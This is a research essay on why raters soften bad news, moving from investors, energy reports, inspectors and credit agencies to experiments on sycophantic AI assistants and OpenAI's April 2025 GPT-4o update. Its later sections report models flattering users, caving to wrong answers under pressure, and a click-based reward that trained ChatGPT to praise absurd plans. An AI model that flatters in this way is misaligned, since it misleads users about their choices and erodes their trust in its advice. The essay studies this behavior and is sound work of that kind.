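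Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed 100,000 individual Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5% after a day when the Dow Jones index dropped. Investors who held only bonds logged in more often when shares were down, so boredom with falling markets is an unlikely explanation for the drop in logins. Curiosity or worry overcame the aversion to looking when the news was bad enough. After one-day falls of more than about 3%, logins were higher than after a flat day, and many people checked their accounts during the crash of 2008.

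Avoiding their accounts in falling markets may even have helped some investors. Those who did so also traded less at those times, and small investors often lose money by selling after a drop. More information does not lead to better decisions if it causes panic.

People seem to avoid thinking about a loss even when they already know about it. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) studied about 97,400 accounts at a British online broker. Customers were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in, on a base of about 45%, if the stock they had bought most recently had risen the day before. The pattern held on weekends, when the market was closed and customers who logged in again could learn nothing new.

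The team then told investors by email how one of their stocks had performed and offered them money to answer questions about it. Those whose stock had gained were 20.8% more likely to accept. In a second experiment, doubling the payment affected acceptance less than whether the stock was up or down. In a third, promising new information about the stock made little difference.

This matters for any company that judges a product by how often people return. An accurate balance after a bad week reduces visits, even if every customer already knew about the loss and none blames the app. The same is probably true of ordinary bank accounts. Olafsson and Pagel found in *The Ostrich in Us* that people log in more when they have cash and less when they carry consumer debt, although people with little money also have fewer transactions to check.

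### When the bad news arrives anyway

A person who can't avoid bad news may still discount it. To test this, Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked participants within groups of ten by their score on an intelligence test or by how attractive others found them. Participants estimated their chance of holding each rank, learned whether they had placed above or below randomly chosen members of their group, and then revised their estimates.

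After good news, people revised their beliefs by close to the amount given by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. After bad news, they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, and their revisions were much less predictable. They also wanted to avoid learning more. In a control task, where the rank was a meaningless number, the direction of the news made no difference, so the participants could do the reasoning.

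Later experiments disagree about whether people generally discount bad news. Coutts found no difference between news that people cared about and neutral news, and Barron's *Belief updating* found no bias toward good news in purely financial matters. Kozakiewicz's *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (2024) lists four studies that found the bias, three that found none and two that found the opposite. Eil and Rao's result may therefore depend on the setup, which is its main weakness.

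Kozakiewicz designed an experiment to find out when the bias appears. Participants took an IQ test and estimated their chance of falling in each tenth of the scores, from rank 1 (the best) to rank 10. A computer then drew a ball from one of two boxes, each equally likely. The first box held balls numbered 1 to 10, and every ball in the second showed the participant's true rank. Participants saw the number and judged how likely the ball was to have come from the second box.

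The right answer depends on what they believed beforehand. If someone gave a rank a probability of $p$ and then drew that number, the chance that it came from the truthful box is $p/(p + 0.1)$. For example, someone who thought they had a 30% chance of being in rank 3 and then drew a 3 should be 75% sure that it came from the truthful box.

People who drew a 1, 2 or 3 rated their number about 10 percentage points more likely to be real than people who drew a worse number did. A control group that judged each possible number before any ball was drawn showed no such bias. The bias therefore seems to come from the feeling that real news produces. A coarse or unimportant signal may be too weak to produce that feeling, which could explain why the financial experiments found no such effect.

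If this is right, flattery about personal qualities is even harder to trace than the break-even example assumed. To recognize the flattery, a user must encounter evidence that the assistant's praise was wrong and believe it. The experiments did not test this directly, and they lasted only one session, whereas in life people may get the same bad news repeatedly for years.

### Paying to avoid a letter

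Opower, an American company, designed home energy reports for utilities to send to their customers. These letters compare a household's energy use with that of similar neighbors and give advice on saving energy. Early versions in Sacramento, California, also gave low users one or two smiley faces and high users a frowning one. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the utility had stopped using the frowns after a few customers became upset.

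According to a journalist's account, the frown was removed because the letter's readers themselves disliked it. But the letter still compared each household with its neighbors, so a household could see that it used more than most. Removing the frown softened the message only if it made people less likely to notice the comparison or act on it. The complaints came from a few customers and are weak evidence of what the rest wanted.

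Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured how much gas customers in upstate New York valued further energy reports after receiving them for a season. J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* gives the total sample as 19,929 households. The researchers used a multiple price list, a series of choices between more reports with one sum of money and no reports with another. Households could receive what they chose, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. Someone who prefers a $5 check to an $8 check plus another year of reports is in effect paying $3 to avoid the reports.

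Households valued another year of reports at a little under $3 on average, but about a third would have given up money to stop them, even though the reports help people cut their bills. Behavioral Scientist suggested that some recipients might feel shame and that a dimly lit house is less pleasant than a bright one. Others may have wanted less mail. The price list recorded how much people disliked the reports but not why, so it is an imperfect measure of belief utility. Households that ignored the survey may also have felt differently from those that answered.

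Most evaluations of such programs compare the energy saved with the cost of sending the reports and leave out what recipients spend, give up or feel. Allcott and Kessler concluded that the reports did more good than harm, but that the usual method might overstate the gains by a total of $620 million. They also estimated that sending reports only to the households where they would do the most good could double the benefit. Their results therefore support choosing recipients more carefully rather than sending everyone a more cheerful report.

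### Inspectors who need repeat customers

Drivers who pay for an emissions test nearly always want their car to pass, because a failure means repairs and the dirty air mostly harms other people. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that 27 American states leave the testing to competing private firms, while 11 run the test sites themselves.

Inspectors have some legitimate discretion, which can prevent a sound car from failing because of a faulty reading. They can also abuse it by retesting a borderline car until it appears to pass. Outright fraud includes testing a cleaner car in place of the real one or diverting the exhaust from the equipment.

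*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New York restricts what stations can charge, which leaves them less room to compete on price, and leniency was one of the few other things they could offer. New stations also appeared to use leniency to win customers.

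The study's size makes a chance result unlikely, but it did not assign competitors to stations at random. Areas with many stations may also have better-kept cars, and records of a car's age and type can correct for that only in part. The evidence about lost customers supports the role of competition, because better-kept cars would not explain why drivers whose cars failed were quicker to leave when they had alternatives. Pass rates also cannot show which passes were false.

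This softening differs from a flattering range meter because the driver may know that the car is dirty and still want the certificate. An owner who later discovers that the pass was undeserved has no reason to complain, so traceability offers no protection unless a regulator checks.

### Bond agencies and online reviewers

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the rating but mostly do not pay for it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business for decades, and politicians and regulators often called for more competition. Then a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share.

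In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn compared US corporate ratings across industries and years where Fitch's market share differed. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, and less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. Companies becoming safer could explain the higher ratings, but not the loss of predictive power.

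Fitch's growth was not random either, which is a serious weakness because the agency may have gained market share in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Their result fits the older view that an agency won't risk its reputation to please one client.

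Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, gained share. Stricter regulation weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. Who the new competitor is and what rules apply may therefore matter more than the number of agencies.

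In 2007, Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, told the company's board that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends," according to Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. He explained that issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. Investors who already own a bond lose money when its rating falls, so even the intended readers can prefer an outdated rating to an accurate one. The remark is strong evidence that people inside the industry felt this pressure, since it came from a named executive and reflected badly on the company, but it does not show how far Moody's gave in.

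Ratings can also drift upward when the raters have nothing to sell. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen over time in five online marketplaces. For one of these, a site where clients hire freelancers, they examined whether the work had improved or the clients had become more generous. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the increase to lower standards.

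The clients inflated their ratings to avoid harming the freelancers they were rating. How much harm a rating does depends on what other clients give. If satisfied clients usually give four stars out of five, a four does no damage, and an honest client can give one comfortably. But if some clients begin to round up to five, the average rises and a four starts to look like a warning. The honest client must then either hurt a competent freelancer or round up too, which raises the average again. Eventually excellent and merely adequate freelancers both have five stars, so the ratings no longer distinguish them.

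The site provided a good test when it added a second form of feedback that freelancers could not see. Clients were candid in it. When the site later made those scores public, they began to rise as well. Clients had been willing to judge the work, but not when doing so could hurt the freelancer. However, the detailed evidence comes from a single marketplace, and the estimate of how much of the rise in ratings came from better work rather than softer standards depends on how the researchers measured satisfaction.

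### How a minority can move a market

Demand for bad news is larger than the behavior of inspectors and raters suggests. After a day of falling share prices, logins were still more than 90% of their usual number, and about two-thirds of the New York households would not have paid to stop their energy reports. Even among people who noticed symptoms of Huntington's disease, 75% in another study took a confirming test. People who avoid information often want it later or in another form.

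A minority can still decide what a firm does if the others have no way to reward candor. Imagine an emissions station with 1,000 regular customers, 60 of whom have cars that should fail. If the station is strict, it loses 20 of those 60, whom it would keep by being lenient. The other 940 pass honestly either way and never learn how the station treats dirty cars, so they cannot leave over its leniency. If slightly more than 2% of them did, the station would keep more customers by being strict.

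Nobody in this example has to prefer dishonesty in general. The 60 want a pass this year, and next year some of them will have newer cars and no stake in lenient inspections. The freelancing site is a more extreme case. Each client might want ratings to be informative and still round up, because one honest score would hurt one freelancer and barely improve the rating system.

The prediction about competition has the most direct support of the theory's four, mainly from the emissions tests. More rivals made stations more lenient where drivers wanted leniency and nobody else could see it. The bond studies would also support the prediction if Becker and Milbourn are right, but Bae and colleagues' result makes that uncertain. Competition doesn't explain every case, since the freelancers' scores rose without any competition between raters.

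Traceability is harder to test because none of these studies changed how easily people could discover an error. The contrasts between them are mostly consistent with the idea that traceability limits distortion. Investors visited Vanguard less when prices fell, but a brokerage that inflated its customers' balances would be caught the first time somebody withdrew the money. It would also be breaking the law, so traceability may not be what keeps balances accurate. Emissions stations faced no such check from their customers and distorted their results much more.

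Bond ratings fit this pattern less well. Defaults are public and costly, so they should discipline the agencies, but they are rare and come years after the rating, and a highly rated company can fail through bad luck. Becker and Milbourn's finding on interest rates suggests another reason. If investors' own judgments increasingly differed from the ratings, some investors had probably noticed that the ratings were less reliable. Their doubts did not restore accuracy, because borrowers paid the agencies. Who pays may therefore matter more than whether readers can detect an error.

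Both the stations and the agencies fit the prediction that raters are more lenient when the people they judge pay them, but neither study included a comparison with similar raters paid by someone else. A randomized experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, made this comparison. Clients on the freelancing site had no fee to lose and still inflated their public scores, so changing who pays would not remove every reason to be lenient.

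## Experiments on whether people prefer flattering AI assistants

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a quarrel with a friend is both its customer and the person it judges. If people prefer flattery, the company behind the assistant has the same incentive to be lenient as an emissions testing station. Experiments have tested this preference since 2025, with results that seem to conflict. People gave assistants lower ratings when they were more critical than an ordinary chatbot, but not higher ratings when they were more flattering than one.

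### How flattering ordinary assistants are

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered the same requests for advice, mostly on Reddit. It reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans."

That figure is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. In a preprint with the same title, which put the figure at 50%, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed the rate for each model. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, while the models did so 77% to 94% of the time. The models averaged about 87%, 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than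 a human" to affirm someone's view. A rate 49 percent higher than the human rate would be only 58%, so the article understated the difference.

These rates cover only answers that took a clear side. More than half of each model's answers and two-thirds of the human answers took no clear side, and the researchers excluded them because annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. With those answers included in the total, GPT-4o openly endorsed the user in 19% of its answers and people did so in 12% of theirs. Two of the 11 models endorsed users about as rarely as people did. The models were more flattering than people overall, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether noncommittal answers are counted.

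The team also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors had asked whether they were in the wrong and been told they were. On average, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. One author had left bags of trash hanging from a branch because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable." Reddit's voters can misjudge who is in the wrong, but the models' answers also compared poorly with the judgments of paid crowdworkers.

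In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann looked for a trend across 54 models from eight companies. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger, they sent the models two opening messages, one from a user leaning each way. Another AI model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

All 54 models gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The earliest models were somewhat less flattering than later ones, but among those released since 2024 the upward trend was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years at that pace to become as flattering as a chatbot the researchers had instructed to encourage users.

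This is fairly good evidence that companies were not competing to make their models more flattering, at least about decisions of this kind. It covers only first replies and excludes personal conflicts and models released after the paper appeared in May 2026. A steady level of flattery could also mean that users don't want more of it, or that companies had already given them as much as they wanted.

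### Assistants that flatter less than usual

Cheng and colleagues tested which kind of assistant people prefer. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling off a party guest list, and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the person's behavior as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite.

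On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the approving version rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, an increase of about 13%. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. The conversation left them about 25% more convinced that they had been right in the conflict and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Two more experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply to someone else's dilemma and imagined the dilemma was their own, found the same preference.

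The experiment's main weakness is its comparison group. The disapproving version was instructed to find the user at fault whatever the user described, so it was no more honest than the approving one. The experiment shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether they prefer approval to candor, because a candid adviser would sometimes approve. The researchers acknowledged that they had no neutral version and explained that people often took neutral replies as approval.

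They also gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users about as often as the approving version did. In effect, the experiment compared a chatbot about as friendly as usual with an unusually harsh one.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o, in random order. One affirmed the person's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the person's reasoning. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

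The neutral version was also less flattering than the ordinary product, because the researchers removed validating language from GPT-4o's answers in a second step. But it was a fairer alternative than a chatbot that always blamed the user, and a majority still preferred the affirming version.

People who chose the affirming version were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. Many people who preferred flattery were apparently looking for understanding. A company that counts only which version people choose cannot tell whether they also thought its advice was good.

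People seem to mistake flattery for fairness. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the live conversations about real conflicts, similar shares of people described the approving chatbot (7%) and the disapproving one (8%) as objective or unbiased without being asked.

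### Accuracy, tone and disagreement

Neither of those experiments included an ordinary assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including one with no special instructions about its personality. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

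In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day workweek should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary one averaged 4.41 and 4.26. People also rated the objective version 0.78 points lower for respectfulness, after statistical adjustments.

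When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the difference was in how easily the user could sway them.

Instructions that made an assistant more accurate under pressure also made people like it less. The experiment does not show that people knowingly prefer an assistant that gets facts wrong, because the participants never saw the accuracy tests and the policy questions had no agreed right answers. People may have liked the objective version less partly because it shook their confidence. They became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, but in only 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary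 version.

Candor did not clearly help in a second experiment, either. Another 198 people wrote two emails, received feedback from one of the four versions, and revised their drafts. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Naveed and Fain pointed out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have disliked its tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone in one of their experiments with imagined dilemmas, making half of the replies sound neutral and half sound like a close friend. Approval raised people's willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.83 points when the reply sounded neutral, but by only 0.26 points when it sounded like a friend. This suggests that a warm tone can offset much of the effect of disagreeing, but the difference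 between the two tones was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

A small experiment points the same way. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix faulty programs using two chatbots. One chatbot went along with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The two were otherwise similar, including in how positive they sounded. The students rated them as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

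But the students did significantly worse with the chatbot that agreed with them. They had spent more time on bad advice and did not blame the chatbot for it, an example of low traceability. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference in ratings, but it found no sign that polite correction drove the students away.

### Assistants that flatter more than usual

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot makes people like it more, as it should if people simply like flattery. The 1,510 participants, all American adults, each made ten of 30 decisions, many involving real money. The decisions included investing in a fund, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger.

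Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions on their own and others after talking with a chatbot for up to four minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated the style of ordinary products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus a request to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. In the average conversation, 62% of the ordinary version's arguments supported the person's initial leaning, compared with 77% of the more flattering version's.

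After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on five-point scales. They also chose whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so people had a reason to choose the chatbot they preferred. This incentive was weak, but Cheng's participants had none, because they only estimated how likely they were to return.

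Extra flattery made the chatbot slightly less popular:

- Usefulness fell by 0.07 points.
- Enjoyment fell by 0.03 points.
- The share of people who wanted the same chatbot again, about 65% overall, fell by 1.5 percentage points.

The first two differences are tiny, though unlikely to be due to chance. The third is less certain (p < 0.10). The company would have gained nothing by adding the extra flattery, although it did not repel people. Using a better model made a much larger difference. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and people were more than five percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again.

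Flattery affected what people decided. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments favored the person's leaning. It also made people more accurate on problems with a right answer. People who talked to the more flattering version ended up about as far apart as those who used no chatbot.

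The likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser can mention something the person has overlooked. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning, and such arguments may be more persuasive because they are less familiar. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The experiment found signs of that in only one of the 30 decisions, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and the evidence was borderline.

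Participants in the experiment were also asked which decisions they wanted to discuss with a chatbot. They were more interested in discussing complicated problems and those with a correct answer, and less interested in discussing moral ones. They did not seek out conversations where the chatbot was more likely to reinforce their leaning. For decisions like these, demand seems to depend on how useful the chatbot is, which gives companies a reason to provide sound advice.

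Naveed and Fain also found that neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction or trust. Satisfaction was slightly lower with both. Only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in either direction.

One reason may be that people like some parts of flattery and dislike others. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot's behavior. The ratings fell into three groups, labeled excitement, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness (excessive eagerness to please). Participants tended to view the chatbot favorably if they saw more excitement and unfavorably if they saw more obsequiousness, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. An instruction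 to flatter more may increase all three, so that the obsequiousness cancels out the appeal of the excitement. However, the participants were rating flattery of someone else, and people may find it harder to notice flattery of themselves.

### How the results fit together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of validation people like best. Suppose people are happiest with an assistant that supports 65% of their views, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that level. An ordinary assistant that supports 60% then scores 25 for dissatisfaction, a more flattering one at 75% scores 100, and a critical one at 25% scores 1,600. People would show a strong preference for flattery in an experiment that compared the critical assistant with the ordinary one, but a mild dislike of it in one that compared the ordinary assistant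 with the more flattering one.

On this account, companies face little pressure to make assistants more and more flattering, but lose approval if they make them much more candid. That would fit the flat trend among the 54 models. Ordinary models would be near the preferred level because companies train and select them partly on what users like.

People don't necessarily prefer the level of flattery that serves them best. In Naveed and Fain's tests, people were happier with the ordinary assistant than with the objective one, even though the ordinary assistant gave in to wrong answers far more often.

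Habit could produce the same pattern. People who have used ordinary chatbots for years may give lower ratings to any assistant that is harsher or more flattering than they are used to. If so, their preferences would adapt to the assistants they use, and a company might be able to make its assistant more candid in small steps without losing approval. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring satisfaction at many levels of flattery among people with different amounts of experience.

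The kind of task probably matters too. A person who describes a quarrel has at least a self-image to protect, so belief utility is high. Someone offered a bonus for calculating a tax bill correctly has little pride at stake and loses money if the answer is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may be more harmful when a decision touches on someone's identity or ego. Their ordinary chatbot moderated choices about as much in moral tasks as in others, but deciding how much to give a stranger differs from admitting that one has hurt a friend.

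Differences between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Naveed and Fain found both results in the same discussions. People rated the assistant that was less flattering than usual lower, but did not rate the more flattering ones higher. Whether flattery is reduced or increased therefore seems to matter more than the subject of the conversation, although the evidence is one fairly small experiment.

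The choice of comparison may also affect estimates of harm. In a separate 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. The affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the harm that Cheng's team attributed to flattery may instead have come from a harsh chatbot talking people into apologizing. This is only a possibility, because the two experiments did not measure exactly the same outcomes.

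### What short, paid sessions leave out

A single-session experiment, like a company's short tests, may end before the harm from flattery appears. For example, someone whom a chatbot talked out of apologizing to a friend may lose that friend a month after filling in the questionnaire. The experiment may also end too early to show whether people come to value a blunt answer that annoyed them at first.

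In the longest of these experiments, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim's team randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal matters. People who used the affirming chatbot felt more understood from the beginning, and that feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

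By the end, people who had used the flattering chatbot were almost as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. These results don't show whether the advice turned out well.

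The experiment also could not show whether flattery keeps customers. About 84% of chatbot users completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three versions. But participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so people who disliked the challenging chatbot had a reason to stay. An irritated user outside the experiment can close the app or try a competitor.

The conversations were also unusual because the researchers supplied a list of topics about questionable behavior, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. They chose these topics because flattery was most likely to matter there. The chatbot also kept no record of earlier conversations, whereas many commercial assistants store information about their users. Memory might make flattery more convincing, or it might help users notice when an assistant approves of two contradictory plans.

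Experience could also change people's tastes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than less frequent users did after talking to the ordinary chatbot. They may have learned to discount its compliments, or people who are good at using advice may use AI more. All four larger research teams recruited Americans, so people elsewhere may want a different balance of warmth and criticism.

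In experiments such as OpenAI's A/B tests, companies can observe users who are not paid to take part and are free to leave, but a return visit does not show whether the last answer helped. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign such users to an ordinary or a more candid assistant for several months, then check whether they had stayed and ask how their decisions had worked out.

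## What happened when AI companies followed user approval

AI companies can see what hundreds of millions of unpaid users like and whether they come back, but they publish little of this data. The public record of how they have used it consists of company statements, a few remarks by named executives, and what employees told reporters anonymously.

### The hidden profiles

Mikhail Parakhin wrote that his team hid the memory profiles because users hated reading them. He said he had fought with the team about it until they showed him his own profile, which "triggered me something awful." He also claimed that this sensitivity led to training that made the chatbot flatter people: "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF." In further posts quoted in The Decoder, he said that turning memory off would not undo such training and that a separate, more direct model would be "too expensive"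 to maintain.

The first claim is fairly strong evidence, because Parakhin described a decision by his own team and admitted reacting as badly as the users did. He did not say how many people complained or whether the profiles were accurate.

The second claim depends partly on whether Parakhin meant Bing, as Willison (2025) assumed, or ChatGPT, as The Decoder and Goedecke did. He had led Microsoft's work on Bing's AI, so "we" and "my team" fit Bing better. But he was posting in April 2025, during a public row over flattery in ChatGPT, and "this batch" seems to refer to that. He may have been combining a memory of his own product with an opinion about ChatGPT. According to Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton*, he had worked closely with OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, but it was unclear how far he spoke for the company.

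It is also unclear why the chatbot needed training to flatter users once the profiles were hidden and they had nothing left to object to. Goedecke argued that without this training, a model with memory would criticize users in conversation. He asked o3, an OpenAI model with access to memory and supposedly without the flattery training, for genuine criticism of his personality. Its criticisms were mostly about how he used AI, such as his habit of changing the subject abruptly.

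Later research suggests that memory can have the opposite effect. MIT researchers collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model and tested how such context changed the answers of five models. The context made four of them more agreeable, and a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect. But commercial models have usually already been trained on human preferences, so the study does not show how a model without that training would use a profile.

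OpenAI's explanations of the flattery do not mention complaints about profiles. The company listed better use of memory among several changes it had made at once, and said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general increase. Parakhin's posts are therefore good evidence that a team hid information because users disliked it, but weak evidence that this led to sycophantic training. The claim about training rests on the word "hence", and Parakhin may not have been involved.

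### The April 2025 update

The flattery Parakhin commented on came from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

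Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

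A small change in weighting can make training reward flattery over candor. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer three points above the candid one. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7, even though the underlying scores are the same.

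Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, people preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed that the testers seemed to like the update, but has not published the results or said how large the difference was.

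The company also had experts talk to each new model, which it called a "vibe check." A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees said that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy.

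In OpenAI's slightly different account, some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts include a warning, but they differ on how specific it was, which matters because a clear warning would make the decision to launch harder to excuse. OpenAI's launch checks also included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

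OpenAI launched the update anyway, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." It finished the release on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality."

Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user, whose Reddit post Willison reproduced, proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, according to the user, suggested investing $30,000 in it. Altman conceded that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

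Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI later said that the new prompt was only a stopgap and that the old phrase, which some observers had blamed, was not the cause. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

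That model, called GG internally, dated from late March, so it was one of the "last couple" of updates that Altman had criticized. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses," which was true compared with HH.

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of ChatGPT is the best documented case of an AI company softening its product by following user approval, because OpenAI itself admitted the mistake. The company explained how the flattery arose and why it released that version. Its explanation does not show that anyone at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people.

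### Why testers liked what other users hated

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up is judging one answer, and one compliment can be pleasant even if the tenth in an afternoon is tiresome. But people complained within hours or days of the launch, so gradual fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

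Averages can also hide a large number of unhappy people. Suppose that of every 100 people in a test, 55 slightly preferred HH, 35 had no preference and 10 couldn't stand it. HH would clearly win, by 55 to 10. But OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If 10% of them couldn't stand HH, that would be 50 million people, and the company would face a very loud protest.

The people who protested were probably unusual, too. Goedecke pointed out that software developers on Twitter do not represent most ChatGPT users, and thought it plausible that the average user loved the praise. He thought the update annoyed people who knew AI well because the flattery was too obvious to work on them. Only OpenAI had the data to check how most users reacted, and it withdrew HH too soon to learn much about its long-term effect.

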